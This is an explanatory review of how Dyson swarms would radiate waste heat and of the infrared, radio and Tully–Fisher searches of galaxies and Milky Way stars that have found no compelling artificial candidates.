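We see each galaxy at a single moment, so the chance of catching one partly settled depends on how long settlement takes. Suppose expansion began at a random time during the past 10 billion years in each galaxy where it happened. If filling a galaxy takes 10 million years, about 1 in 1,000 of these galaxies would be partly settled now. If it takes 300 million years, about 3 in 100 would be, and if it takes a billion years, about 1 in 10. The rest of these galaxies would already be full, and galaxies where no expander arose would be untouched. Wright and colleagues trace this idea to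 Hart, who argued that spacefaring life in the Milky Way should be "either galaxy-spanning or non-existent".

For the same reason, a million untouched stars in the Milky Way are not a million separate pieces of evidence, because a single expander that started here long ago would have changed nearly all of them. Other galaxies provide more independent evidence, since expansion could have started separately in each one.

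Short-lived settlements could leave a galaxy partly occupied indefinitely. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars* takes red dwarfs to be 73 percent of all stars, but most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so settlers who wanted only red dwarfs could occupy most of a galaxy's stars without greatly dimming it. *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of examining separate parts of a galaxy, which could reveal settlement that has reached only some of them. How visible an old settlement is also depends on how long its swarms last.

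### Where the engineering could fail

A civilization could fill the Galaxy even at Voyager's speed, so it does not need fast ships. But slow ships must still work when they arrive. A ten-light-year trip takes 1,000 years at a hundredth of light speed and 300,000 years at the 10 kilometres per second of the 2021 simulation. Wright and colleagues concede that our own probes will have lost power long before they could reach another star. They see this as an engineering problem, but nobody has built a machine that shows they are right.

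The machine must then rebuild a whole industry from rock and ice, including the means to make more ships. If that is impossible without cargo from home, the number of ships stops doubling, and even a billion years would be enough to reach only a small part of the Galaxy. Each settlement must also found, on average, at least one lasting successor before it dies. If ships often fail or colonies seldom survive, the average could fall below one, and expansion would then stop near its starting point even if the settlers wanted to continue.

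The energy needed for interstellar travel could have the same effect by putting people off. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of light speed would need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules. That is about six years of the entire energy supply of a civilization of 900 billion people spread through its solar system. However, Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would collect the same energy in about a twentieth of a second, so the energy requirement is a good explanation only for civilizations that have not enclosed their own star.

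Armstrong and Sandberg admit that there may be some fundamental limit on automation, or on how long machines can work, but they consider this a demanding explanation because the limit would have to apply to every species. It seems less demanding than they suggest. A limit set by physics or materials would apply to every species without the remarkable coincidence that a shared custom among unrelated species would require.

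If ships cannot last, cannot copy themselves, or seldom found lasting settlements, unaltered galaxies are no evidence about what capable agents want. Unaltered stars would still be some evidence, because a civilization can take apart a planet in its own system without interstellar ships. They would be uninformative only if the process Armstrong and Sandberg describe at Mercury, in which solar collectors power the mining of material for more collectors, also failed. Even if their figures were too optimistic by a factor of a thousand, a collector would need about seven years to gather the energy for its replacement, so the process would still work if collectors lasted longer than that.

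## Why captured starlight comes back out as infrared heat

A finished swarm of collectors around the Sun would absorb the Sun's whole output. Its owners could run factories, farms or computers on that power, but friction, electrical resistance and metabolism would eventually turn all of it into heat. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so the swarm would have to radiate it, producing the infrared glow that Dyson proposed to look for.

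Wright (2020) argues in *Dyson Spheres* that a swarm that stored the starlight it captured as heat, motion or chemical fuel would soon melt or fly apart, since the Sun gives off enough energy to dismantle Jupiter in less than 1,000 years. Any swarm that lasts long enough for us to find it must therefore give off energy as fast as it collects it.

### The energy budget

For their search for civilizations with large energy supplies, Wright and colleagues described this budget with five quantities, which they call AGENT after the symbols α, γ, ε, ν and T. The first four are powers, expressed as shares of the available starlight, which is the total output of the star or, for a galaxy, of all its stars. The last column gives their 2014 estimates for humanity, as shares of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

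| Symbol | Meaning | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| α | Starlight that artificial structures absorb (the covering fraction) | about 10⁻⁷ |
| ε | Energy from other sources, such as nuclear power | about 10⁻⁴ |
| γ | Waste heat radiated as light, mostly infrared | about 10⁻⁴ |
| ν′ | Energy that leaves in any other form, such as radio beams or neutrinos | negligible |
| T | Temperature of the waste heat | about 285 K |

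The prime on ν′ is a later addition, which Curtis and colleagues use because ν alone usually stands for frequency. Since the energy coming in must equal the energy going out,

α + ε = γ + ν′

Astronomers usually drop ε and ν′. They drop ε because a star is far more massive than everything else nearby. The Sun's planets have about a thousandth of its mass, and even converting that mass perfectly into energy would yield only about as much as the Sun radiates in its lifetime. The case for dropping ν′ is weaker, since it rests on the observation that nearly everything people do with energy ends as heat. Without these terms, α = γ, so the power missing from the starlight equals the power in the infrared glow.

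A civilization can still be detectable when the approximation fails. Wright and colleagues consider one that feeds one Jupiter mass to a spinning black hole over five billion years and turns 40 percent of that mass into energy. This would supply about as much power as the Sun, so ε would be 1 and α could be zero. The star would look undimmed, but the waste heat would be as bright as that of a complete Dyson sphere.

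### Temperature and distance

A complete sphere of radius R that radiates from its outer surface gives off 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is a constant of nature. The star gives off 4πR\*²σT\*⁴, where R\* and T\* are its own radius and surface temperature. Setting the two equal gives

T = T\* × √(R\*/R)

The Sun's surface temperature is 5,772 K and its radius is 0.00465 AU (one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun). The wavelength at which an object's thermal emission peaks, in microns, is about 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvin.

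| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Peak wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.155 AU | 1,000 K | 2.9 microns |
| 1 AU | 394 K | 7.4 microns |
| 1.7 AU | 300 K | 9.7 microns |
| 15.5 AU | 100 K | 29 microns |

Dyson's shell at 2 AU would have a temperature of 278 K, within the range he gave. Published temperatures for a sphere at 1 AU range from about 250 K to 394 K, largely because the calculations use different assumptions about the radiating surface. A thin swarm whose members can radiate heat in every direction has up to four times the radiating area of a closed shell, which would lower the temperature from 394 K to as little as 278 K.

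A sphere around a fainter star must be smaller to reach the same temperature. *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram* (Amiri, 2026) gives a temperature of 157 K for a sphere half an AU from a typical red dwarf. By the same formula, a 300 K sphere around that star would have a radius of 0.14 AU. At equal thickness, it would use about 1/150 as much material as a 300 K sphere around the Sun.

The infrared gain is much easier to notice than the visible loss. Suppose swarms absorb 15 percent of the light from a galaxy whose starlight has a typical temperature of 4,000 K, and radiate at 255 K. The galaxy becomes 15 percent dimmer in visible light, which nobody would notice without knowing how bright it should be. Wright and colleagues put the infrared brightening at nearly seven magnitudes, a factor of almost 600, but their approximation holds only at wavelengths well beyond the peak of the waste heat.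 The full formula still gives a factor of about 135 at 22 microns and 30 at 12 microns.

### Computing and the best use of starlight

Computers also turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. Even an ideal processor must release some heat whenever it erases information, and reversible computers, which avoid most erasure, would still have to erase their errors. More efficient hardware does more calculation with each joule but still releases that energy as heat.

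Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asked how builders should arrange their material if only the laws of physics limited them. At most, a fraction 1 − T/T\* of the starlight can do work, where T is the sphere's temperature and T\* is the star's. For a 394 K sphere around the Sun, that is 93 percent. The other 7 percent is heat from the start, and the rest becomes heat after it does work.

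Builders with little material should put it as close to the star as it can survive, because the extra light outweighs the loss in efficiency. For a single ideal collector, the best distance is about 1.6 times the star's radius. The formula gives a temperature above 4,500 K there, so in practice the material's melting point would limit how close it could go. A swarm early in its construction might therefore glow in the near-infrared, at shorter wavelengths than Dyson proposed to search.

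Builders with plenty of material can enlarge the sphere to cool it, but each addition helps less. Halving the share of starlight that can do no work takes 16 times the material, and doubling the material speeds up computation by only about 20 percent. Wright also found that the best swarms let some starlight escape, perhaps a tenth if the collectors orbit at random and some shade others. Even a finished swarm might therefore look like a faint star with a strong infrared glow.

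Robert Bradbury proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested spheres in which each runs its computers on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that an ideal outer sphere could do all the calculation alone, and that with imperfect engines the inner spheres reduce the total amount of calculation. Nesting helps with other activities, because the same energy can do a second job at a lower temperature. Five spheres at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, and the escaping heat would be at 10 K. But the sphere at 10 K would have to be about 1,500 AU from the Sun, and the three warmest would do more than 60 percent of the work.

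Wright's results are limits for ideal machines, and the preference for warm spheres depends on material being scarce. That assumption is fairly safe if the builders have only a few planets to take apart, but less so if they can bring in matter from elsewhere.

### Ways to avoid the signature

A civilization could make its waste heat too cold for mid-infrared telescopes to detect, but it would need a much larger radiator. The power radiated from each square metre falls with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator ten times colder needs 10,000 times the area to emit the same power. Wright and colleagues therefore expect waste heat between 150 and 600 K. Cooling the radiator from 290 K to 29 K would raise the share of sunlight that can do work only from 95 to 99.5 percent.

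The planets contain enough matter for much colder spheres, though. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that Jupiter's mass could form a shell one millimetre thick and 81 AU from the Sun. By the formula above, it would radiate at about 44 K, a common temperature for interstellar dust. Sunlight would blow away material lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre, which sets the physical limit. For Jupiter's mass at this limit, Wright's 2020 review gives a radius of 30 AU and a temperature of 71 K, but these figures match 0.8 grams per square *centimetre*. The density he states gives about 2,900 AU and 7 K.

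The better argument against very cold spheres is that they would be films so thin that they could hardly hold machinery. A shell as thick as Wright's standard one, which spreads Jupiter's mass over a sphere at 1 AU, would need more than two solar masses to reach 99 percent efficiency. A builder who wanted only to stay cold could still use a thin film. The film would not be completely invisible, because light from other stars would keep it at about 4 K, slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background.

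Builders could also beam the heat in one direction. To squeeze it into a hundredth of the sky, they would need either 100 times the radiating area or a radiator about three times hotter, and the hotter radiator would leave less of the starlight able to do work. Observers outside the beam would see nothing, but those inside it would see a source 100 times brighter and could detect it from ten times as far away. If builders pointed their beams at random, a few swarms would be very conspicuous, and the beams from a whole galaxy of swarms would average out to the usual glow. Beaming would hide a swarm only if its builders aimed away from particular observers, which requires a reason to hide.

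Energy can also leave as laser light, radio waves or neutrinos, which the AGENT budget counts under ν′. A sphere at 1 AU that sent out as much energy in these forms as physics allows would cool to 160 K and radiate only about 3 percent of the star's power as heat. But it would still block the starlight, so an astronomer who knew the star's distance and type could notice that the star was far too faint. Wright and colleagues concede that a search for heat would fail if every civilization dumped its waste energy as neutrinos, or into dark matter by some unknown physics. If there were an easy way to do this, it would not be surprising for every civilization to use it, but nobody knows of one.

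A star's output would have to be stored as mass, for instance as antimatter. A billion years of sunlight, converted perfectly, would come to only about 22 Earth masses. The limit on efficiency still applies, so at least a few percent of the power would escape as heat. Builders could instead save the fuel by taking the star apart. For the Sun, this would take as much energy as it emits in about 30 million years, or 0.3 percent of its lifetime. We would therefore be unlikely to see a star being dismantled, and a survey of stars would miss any that were already gone.

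Finally, a sphere could return energy to the star. The star's surface would heat up and radiate most of this energy away again, but if enough heat reached the interior, the star would expand and its nuclear reactions would slow down. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), a search for partial Dyson spheres, reports calculations of this effect by Macy Huston and Jason Wright. To change the nuclear output of a Sun-like star by 1 percent, a sphere must return at least 45 percent of the star's light, while for the smallest stars about 1 percent is enough. A 1,000 K sphere that covered 90 percent of a Sun-like star would return only 0.04 percent if it reflected nothing, so the effect hardly matters for ordinary collectors.

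The extreme case is a perfect mirror around the star, the subject of *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022). The mirror would hide the star by letting no light escape, and it might make the star's fuel last longer. It is still unknown whether a star like the Sun could reach equilibrium inside before it used up its hydrogen. The mirror could not power a civilization, because an engine needs somewhere cold to send its heat.

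### Natural sources that look the same

Like a swarm, dust absorbs starlight and radiates the energy in the infrared. Wright and colleagues fitted their model to an ordinary spiral galaxy as if civilizations were responsible for all its infrared light. The fit was essentially perfect, with 20 percent of the starlight re-emitted at 200 K.

| Natural source | Why it resembles waste heat | What can give it away |
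|---|---|---|
| Debris disk, the rubble orbiting a star | Turns up to 1 percent of the starlight into infrared | The star is usually under a billion years old, and sharp images show a flat disk |
| Young star | Dust left from its formation surrounds it | X-rays, or a position in a star-forming region |
| Aging giant star | Sheds warm dust | Far more luminous than the Sun, once its distance is known |
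| Starburst galaxy, which is forming stars very fast | Dust can turn about 35 percent of the starlight into infrared | Large amounts of carbon monoxide and a strong far-infrared glow |
| Active galactic nucleus, a black hole swallowing gas | Heats the dust around it | The glow comes from the galaxy's centre |

Distant dusty galaxies can also look like single red stars until a measurement of distance or a sharper image separates them.

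Debris disks are the hardest to rule out because astronomers describe them by their infrared share and temperature, which are the same quantities as γ and T, so a catalogue of debris disks is also a list of possible Dyson spheres. Amiri expects a real sphere to lack the bump near 10 microns that silicate dust often produces, but many disks also have fairly smooth spectra, so this test isn't enough on its own.

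Whole galaxies allow a better check. Dust thick enough to explain a strong infrared glow should also redden the light from the galaxy's glowing gas, but Curtis and colleagues point out that swarms around individual stars need not. A galaxy with excess infrared but too little reddening would be a serious candidate. Dyson wanted at least two independent unusual features before anyone called an object artificial. In 1966 he suggested looking for irregular flickering from starlight passing through gaps in the swarm, and for stray radio noise from its machinery.

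## What searches of other galaxies have found

A galaxy full of Dyson swarms should be unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers have looked for both effects, in samples ranging from 129 galaxies to about three million, and have found no galaxy that needs a civilization to explain it. How much this means depends on how many galaxies each search covered and how much of a galaxy's starlight a civilization would have to capture to be detected.

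### Galaxies too faint for their mass

James Annis carried out the first search in 1999. Spiral galaxies that rotate faster have more mass and normally shine more brightly, a pattern called the Tully–Fisher relation. Elliptical galaxies follow a similar rule that involves their size and the speeds of their stars. Swarms would hide starlight without removing mass, so a galaxy with most of its stars enclosed would be much fainter than its motions suggest. Wright and colleagues report that Annis checked 57 spirals and 106 ellipticals and found none missing more than 75 percent of its expected light. Erik Zackrisson and colleagues also looked for abnormally faint galaxies in 2015.

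This method would work even if the waste heat were too cold for infrared telescopes or escaped as neutrinos, but galaxies naturally scatter around the relation. Curtis and colleagues tested a related check, which compares the mass of a galaxy's visible stars with the mass that their motions imply. A swarm would shift a galaxy by twice the natural scatter only if it captured at least 41 percent of the starlight.

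Finding nothing in 163 galaxies doesn't mean that no galaxy anywhere is enclosed. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all galaxies are. The chance that a random sample of *N* galaxies contains none of them is (1 − *f*)^*N*, which shrinks as *f* grows. The usual upper limit is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

If a search of n galaxies finds none that are enclosed, the upper limit on the enclosed fraction is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For Annis's 163 galaxies, the limit is 1.8 percent. This limit holds only if the search would have noticed every enclosed galaxy in the sample, and if the sample resembles the galaxies we want to know about.

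### A hundred thousand galaxies in the infrared

In 2010 NASA's WISE satellite began mapping the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns, with about a thousand times the sensitivity of IRAS. Wright and colleagues used its data for a search called Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies, or G-HAT, and published their main result for galaxies in 2015. They kept only objects that looked extended at 12 microns, because most natural objects that could be mistaken for alien technology, such as dusty stars and very distant galaxies, appear as points. They also excluded the band of sky along the Milky Way's disk.

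This gave them 202,851 objects, many of which were not galaxies. They used automatic checks to remove more than half, then sorted the remaining 75,846 by eye. The most convincing false candidates were caused by afterimages that bright stars left in the 12-micron detector. When an afterimage fell on an ordinary galaxy, the galaxy appeared to have normal starlight and an enormous infrared excess, much as a Type III galaxy would. These were easy to reject because the excess was missing from most of the individual exposures.

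Wright and colleagues estimated that their search had tested about 100,000 galaxies, meaning that about that many would have passed their cuts if they had been full of waste heat. They got this figure by counting the galaxies that looked large enough at the two shortest wavelengths, where starlight dominates. The two counts were 111,617 and 104,039. They couldn't use the number of galaxies left after their cuts, because the cuts had removed ordinary ellipticals, which are faint at 12 microns.

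For each red object, they calculated how much of the starlight could be re-emitted as waste heat, assuming the galaxy contained only old stars and no dust. Real galaxies contain dust, so this method exaggerates the possible waste heat. Even so, no galaxy exceeded 85 percent, and only 50 exceeded 50 percent. By the 3/*N* rule, fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 can be more than 85 percent enclosed. A civilization that left the stars uncovered and got its energy elsewhere could produce up to 5.7 times as much power as the galaxy's stars and still fall within the 85 percent limit.

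The 85 percent limit comes from NGC 4355, a natural galaxy where a black hole is heating the dust around it. Arp 220, the standard example of a nearby starburst, is third on the list, and the fourth and fifth entries are pairs of galaxies whose interaction has set off rapid star formation. Wright and colleagues think all 50 galaxies have natural explanations, which would lower the limit to 50 percent, but they say they haven't rigorously verified this.

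The longer list of candidates also limits how common galaxies full of swarms could be, even without follow-up. Only 563 objects, some of them inside our own Galaxy, could be re-emitting more than 25 percent of their starlight. If all of them were galaxies full of swarms, they would make up only about 0.6 percent of the galaxies surveyed. This figure is rough because the estimate of 100,000 galaxies surveyed was for galaxies with twice as much waste heat.

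Wright and colleagues also checked some "dark" galaxies, which contain hydrogen gas but show no stars in visible light. A galaxy whose stars were all enclosed might look like this, but WISE detected no infrared glow from any of the dark galaxies they checked.

### Following up the reddest galaxies

*The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (Garrett 2015) used radio data to test 93 of the G-HAT candidates. Massive young stars heat dust, which glows in the infrared, and the same star formation also produces radio waves, so infrared and radio emission are correlated across galaxies whose luminosities differ by a factor of 100,000. Swarms would add infrared light but hardly any radio emission, so a galaxy full of them should be far brighter in the infrared than expected from its radio output.

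Garrett compared infrared brightness at 22 microns with radio brightness at 20 centimetres for the 92 candidates that a radio survey had covered. Most showed the usual relationship between the two. On average, the candidates were about three times brighter in the infrared, relative to radio, than 124 ordinary galaxies, as expected for a list chosen for strong infrared emission. Nine were more than 100 times brighter in the infrared than in radio. Astronomers had already studied three of these in depth and explained them by dense bursts of star formation or black holes buried in dust. Garrett thought the other six deserved another look, and concluded that Type III civilizations are either very rare in the nearby Universe or absent from it.

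This test can rule out that a galaxy is mostly artificial, but it is much less able to detect a partial swarm. For a candidate with the average ratio to join the nine outliers, waste heat would have to make it about 4.5 times brighter at 22 microns, which means supplying nearly 80 percent of its light at that wavelength.

### A galaxy kept just above the temperature of space

G-HAT assumed that waste heat has a temperature between about 100 and 600 K. Lacki (2016) argued in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* that a civilization able to enclose a galaxy might emit its waste heat at much lower temperatures.

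His argument begins with the difficulty of building warm spheres around bright stars. About 85 percent of a galaxy's light comes from stars at least ten times as luminous as the Sun, and a sphere around a brighter star must be larger to stay at a comfortable temperature. With walls as heavy as those of a building, a habitable sphere around the Sun would need about 60 Earth masses of material. One around a red giant could need up to a thousand Jupiter masses, about as much as the star contains. Most of the available matter would be hydrogen and helium, so the builders would need fusion reactors the size of small stars to turn it into solid material.

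Builders who wanted only energy could use much thinner collectors and would have no reason to keep them at 300 K. Cooling them to 3 K would give an engine only about 6 percent more work from the same starlight. A computer would gain far more, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same power could erase a hundred times as many bits. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early Universe, sets the lower limit on temperature by keeping empty space at 2.7 K.

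Lacki proposes a "blackbox", an entire galaxy behind an opaque screen of artificial dust. The grains would be tiny antennas, ideally made of carbon nanotubes, and he calculates that galaxies contain enough material to make them. Each grain could also hold microscopic computers, sensors and transmitters, which would let the screen double as a communications network. Artificial intelligences could live in it, since they would not need warmth. The screen would be very cold because the light would escape from a surface as large as the galaxy. Around a galaxy as luminous as the Milky Way, a screen 65,000 light-years in radius would settle at about 3.5 K.

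Such an object would appear as a patch of sky slightly warmer than the microwave background. The Planck satellite mapped the whole sky for small temperature differences like these, so its data could also be used to search for blackboxes. Lacki checked Planck's catalogue of compact sources at 100 gigahertz and found none with the right spectrum. Planck would have detected an enclosed galaxy like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years, a volume that holds some three million galaxies, and could have detected enclosed clusters of galaxies much farther away. Lacki estimated that a closer study of the same catalogue could test 30 million galaxies.

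By the 3/*N* rule, fewer than one galaxy in a million is a blackbox. Lacki concluded that Type III societies "basically do not exist within the observable Universe", which goes further than his data, because one in a million would still allow a hundred thousand of them among its hundred billion or more galaxies. His limit also applies only to galaxies that are completely enclosed and very cold, as Curtis and colleagues point out. A screen with large gaps would let starlight through and warm the sky less.

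### Caps on twenty thousand galaxies

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits on waste heat from alien structures without trying to explain any galaxy's infrared light. They started with about 22,400 nearby galaxies and kept 19,617 after removing those with unreliable data or with the colours of active nuclei or starbursts. They added three times the measurement error to each galaxy's brightness at 12 and 22 microns and treated the totals as possible waste heat. They then calculated the most power that a Dyson swarm at a given temperature could radiate without exceeding the total at either wavelength.

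For the typical galaxy, this cap was 500 to 900 million times the Sun's output, depending on the temperature, or 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. That sounds far stricter than G-HAT's 85 percent. Huang and colleagues also applied the 3/*N* rule to their caps and concluded that at most 0.016 percent of nearby galaxies, or about one in 6,200, could have 300 K swarms re-emitting at least 21 percent of a Milky Way's starlight.

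Curtis and colleagues object that these percentages don't describe any actual galaxy, because Huang and colleagues divided a typical cap on a swarm's brightness by the starlight of a standard galaxy instead of estimating each galaxy's own output. The method also cannot detect a swarm, only limit how bright one could be. Huang and colleagues also excluded galaxies with the colours of active nuclei and starbursts, where waste heat is hardest to tell from natural emission, and may have excluded a galaxy that does host a swarm.

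Huang and colleagues anticipated the last point and reported that keeping those galaxies in the sample hardly changed their limits. This isn't very reassuring, because they treated a galaxy as tested at a given level only if its cap fell below that level. A galaxy with more waste heat than that would have a higher cap and drop out of the count, so the number of detections would be zero whatever the galaxies contained. The caps do show that about 95 percent of the 19,617 galaxies emit less than 21 percent of a Milky Way's starlight as 300 K waste heat. The other 980 or so are bright enough in the infrared to hide that much waste heat, though ordinary dust probably explains their brightness.

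### Accounting for all of a galaxy's light

Curtis and colleagues examined a much smaller sample of 129 nearby galaxies more closely. They used matched brightness measurements in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to 24 microns, to model each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole. They then added a swarm to the model, which dimmed the starlight and re-emitted the lost power in the infrared. The ultraviolet and visible bands show roughly how much dust there is and how strongly the stars are heating it, which limits how much infrared light the model can attribute to dust. Curtis and colleagues counted a swarm as detected only if it improved the fit enough to justify the two parameters it added, its covering fraction and temperature.

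They tested this method by adding simulated 300 K swarms to the measurements of every galaxy at eleven levels of coverage, from 0 to 50 percent, which gave 1,419 test cases. In elliptical galaxies, the method detected half of the swarms at 4 to 5 percent coverage and all of them at 25 percent. In spirals, where dust and new stars produce plenty of infrared light, it detected about a fifth of the swarms at 15 percent coverage and half at 20 percent. It never reported a swarm where they hadn't added one.

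Curtis and colleagues fitted the real measurements of the 129 galaxies and found no evidence favouring a swarm in any of them. For 29 quiet galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, the typical upper limit on the covering fraction was 0.3 percent. This is lower than the detection threshold because ruling out a swarm of a given size takes less evidence than detecting one. The limits were much weaker, at 50 to 70 percent, for galaxies with black holes buried in dust.

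For one of these, M77, the best fit with a swarm in the model put 18 percent of the starlight into waste heat at about 480 K, but the model without a swarm explained the measurements about equally well. When Curtis and colleagues left out the centre of the galaxy, where the black hole is, the figure fell to 10 percent, with an uncertainty wide enough to make zero plausible. A civilization spread through the galaxy should have produced waste heat in the outer disk too.

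For the limit on galaxies in general, *N* is the number of imaginary swarms that the method recovered. At 25 percent coverage it recovered 112 out of 129, so fewer than 2.6 percent of similar galaxies can have swarms of that size. At 10 percent coverage it recovered 28, for a limit of 10.1 percent, and at 5 percent it recovered 19, for a limit of 14.6 percent. This avoids the problem with the flux caps, because *N* depends on what the method could have found in each galaxy, whatever the galaxy really contains. The weak point is that the sample is not random. It came from an atlas chosen to cover many kinds of galaxy, including colliding ones and those with active nuclei.

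### Many galaxies or small swarms

The table puts the limits side by side.

| Search | Galaxies | Starlight captured | Largest share of galaxies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annis | 163 | more than 75% | 1.8% |
| Wright and colleagues | about 100,000 | more than 85% | 0.003% |
| Lacki | about 3 million | all of it, re-emitted near 3 K | 0.0001% |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | at least 21% of a Milky Way's output | 0.016% by their count, about 5% from the caps alone |
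| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 25% | 2.6% |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 5% | 14.6% |

If one galaxy in a thousand were almost completely enclosed, the G-HAT sample would contain about a hundred of them, and they would be very hard to miss. The sample of 129 galaxies studied by Curtis and colleagues would have an 88 percent chance of containing none. If instead a fifth of all galaxies had swarms covering 5 percent of their starlight, the G-HAT sample would contain about 20,000 of them, but they would look like ordinary dusty galaxies. Curtis and colleagues would expect to detect about four, and would have only about a 1.4 percent chance of finding none.

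The large samples can therefore be used to estimate how rare it is for a galaxy to have nearly all its starlight in use, and the small one to test whether modest use is common. Adding galaxies to a shallow survey does not help it detect smaller swarms, because natural dust limits the sensitivity in every galaxy. Better measurements of each galaxy do help. When Curtis and colleagues repeated their tests with only the bands that existing wide surveys provide, the smallest swarms they could detect in quiet galaxies were three to four times larger. They estimate that about 10 million galaxies already have archival data that would allow this kind of search at the coarser sensitivity.

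### What none of them could see

These searches leave a temperature gap between Lacki's, which covers screens within a degree or so of the microwave background, and the infrared searches, which begin at about 100 K. Natural dust in ordinary star-forming galaxies glows at around 20 K, within that gap. Curtis and colleagues found that a swarm colder than about 25 K would emit outside all of their 24 bands, and that their model could make up for the missing starlight by assuming a more massive galaxy. Only a comparison of that mass with the galaxy's motions could reveal such a swarm, and only if it was large.

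Even within the temperature range that searches cover, swarms are easier to detect at 300 K than at 100 K or 600 K. In a test on 15 galaxies, Curtis and colleagues detected 80 percent of the 300 K swarms in spirals and disturbed galaxies at 25 percent coverage, but almost none of the colder or hotter ones until coverage reached about 50 percent. A 100 K swarm looks like cold dust, and a 600 K swarm looks like starlight or hot dust around a black hole.

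The catalogues may already include a swarm that has been mistaken for something else. When Curtis and colleagues added imaginary swarms to elliptical galaxies and fitted them with a model that had no swarm, the fits accounted for the extra infrared light with a bright active nucleus or a burst of new stars. At 50 percent coverage, the fitted nucleus was about a thousand times too powerful. An old, quiet galaxy that seems to have a powerful nucleus but shows no other sign of one would be worth re-examining.

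Light from the typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample takes about 280 million years to reach us, so we would not see an expansion that began there more recently. Searches could also miss civilizations that enclosed only dim stars.

The largest limitation of these searches is that they can detect only energy capture on a large scale. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, using their method on the Sun's surroundings. The smallest patch of sky that WISE can separate at 22 microns would contain about a thousand stars, with a combined output of about 500 Suns. Swarms would have to capture 15 to 100 Suns' worth of that light before the astronomer could detect them. A swarm around Sirius alone, which is about 25 times as luminous as the Sun, might be just enough. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be more than ten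 times too faint, so a Type II civilization could exist in one of the nearest galaxies without any of these searches detecting it.

Humanity is much further from the threshold. According to Curtis and colleagues, the solar panels people have put into space produce about 40 megawatts of waste heat. If every star in the astronomer's patch had a civilization with that many panels, their combined signal would still be about 10¹⁷ times too weak. Even counting the energy humanity uses on the ground, a thousand civilizations using energy at our 2015 rate would be more than 300 billion times too faint.

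## What searches of stars in the Milky Way have found

A single Dyson sphere in another galaxy would usually be too faint to detect, so astronomers look for individual spheres around stars in the Milky Way. The largest early searches, from Slysh's in 1985 to Carrigan's in 2009, used the IRAS catalogue of about 250,000 infrared sources. Most early searches looked for complete spheres, and none found a compelling candidate. IRAS did not measure distances, which astronomers need to tell a Dyson swarm from a dusty giant star.

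### Limits from 290 million stars

The European satellite Gaia has since measured distances to a large part of the Galaxy's visible stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres*, combined its data with those of WISE. They calculated how ordinary stars would look with swarms that covered 1 to 90 percent of them, at temperatures between 100 and 1,000 K. At 90 percent, a star becomes ten times fainter in visible light and far brighter in the mid-infrared, so it looks very different from a bare star of the same kind. They counted the real stars that looked like this in all four WISE bands and treated every one as a possible sphere, so their upper limits may be too high.

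Among 270,000 stars within about 330 light-years, fewer than about 1 in 50,000 could have a 300 K Dyson sphere that is 90 percent complete. Among 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years, the limit is weaker, about 1 in 1,250, because WISE cannot detect faint infrared sources that far away.

In the nearby sample, 1 in 50,000 is about five stars. Even if astronomers found a natural explanation for all five, the upper limit from the 3/*N* rule would still be about 1 in 90,000, so lookalikes have little effect on the limit for nearly complete spheres. They matter much more for partial ones, because the less of a star a swarm covers, the more natural objects resemble it. Young stars still surrounded by dust are among the most problematic lookalikes.

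### Seven red dwarfs out of five million

*Project Hephaistos II* (2024), by the same team, searched for individual candidates among about five million stars within 980 light-years that appear in Gaia, WISE and 2MASS, a near-infrared survey. The team kept stars that had excess light at both 12 and 22 microns and whose light across wavelengths matched a star plus a partial sphere. They used 100-micron sky maps to reduce contamination, checked whether the 3.4-micron and 12-micron light came from the same place, and dropped weak detections. They also removed stars with signs of youth, such as varying brightness or, where a spectrum existed, the glow of hydrogen falling onto the star.

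Seven stars remained, labelled A to G, all of them red dwarfs. In the best-fitting models, swarms covered 7 to 17 percent of the star and had temperatures of 100 to 275 K. Dust did not easily explain the candidates. Some stars have "extreme" debris disks, which turn more than 1 percent of the starlight into infrared and probably form when planets or moons collide. But astronomers have found these mostly around stars closer to the Sun in mass, and the few known around red dwarfs show the hydrogen emission that the candidates lacked.

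In 2024, Contardo and Hogg published a separate search that used machine learning to find stars with excess infrared light. Their method is a useful alternative to fitting models of Dyson spheres, but any star it selects from WISE data has to pass the same check on where the light comes from.

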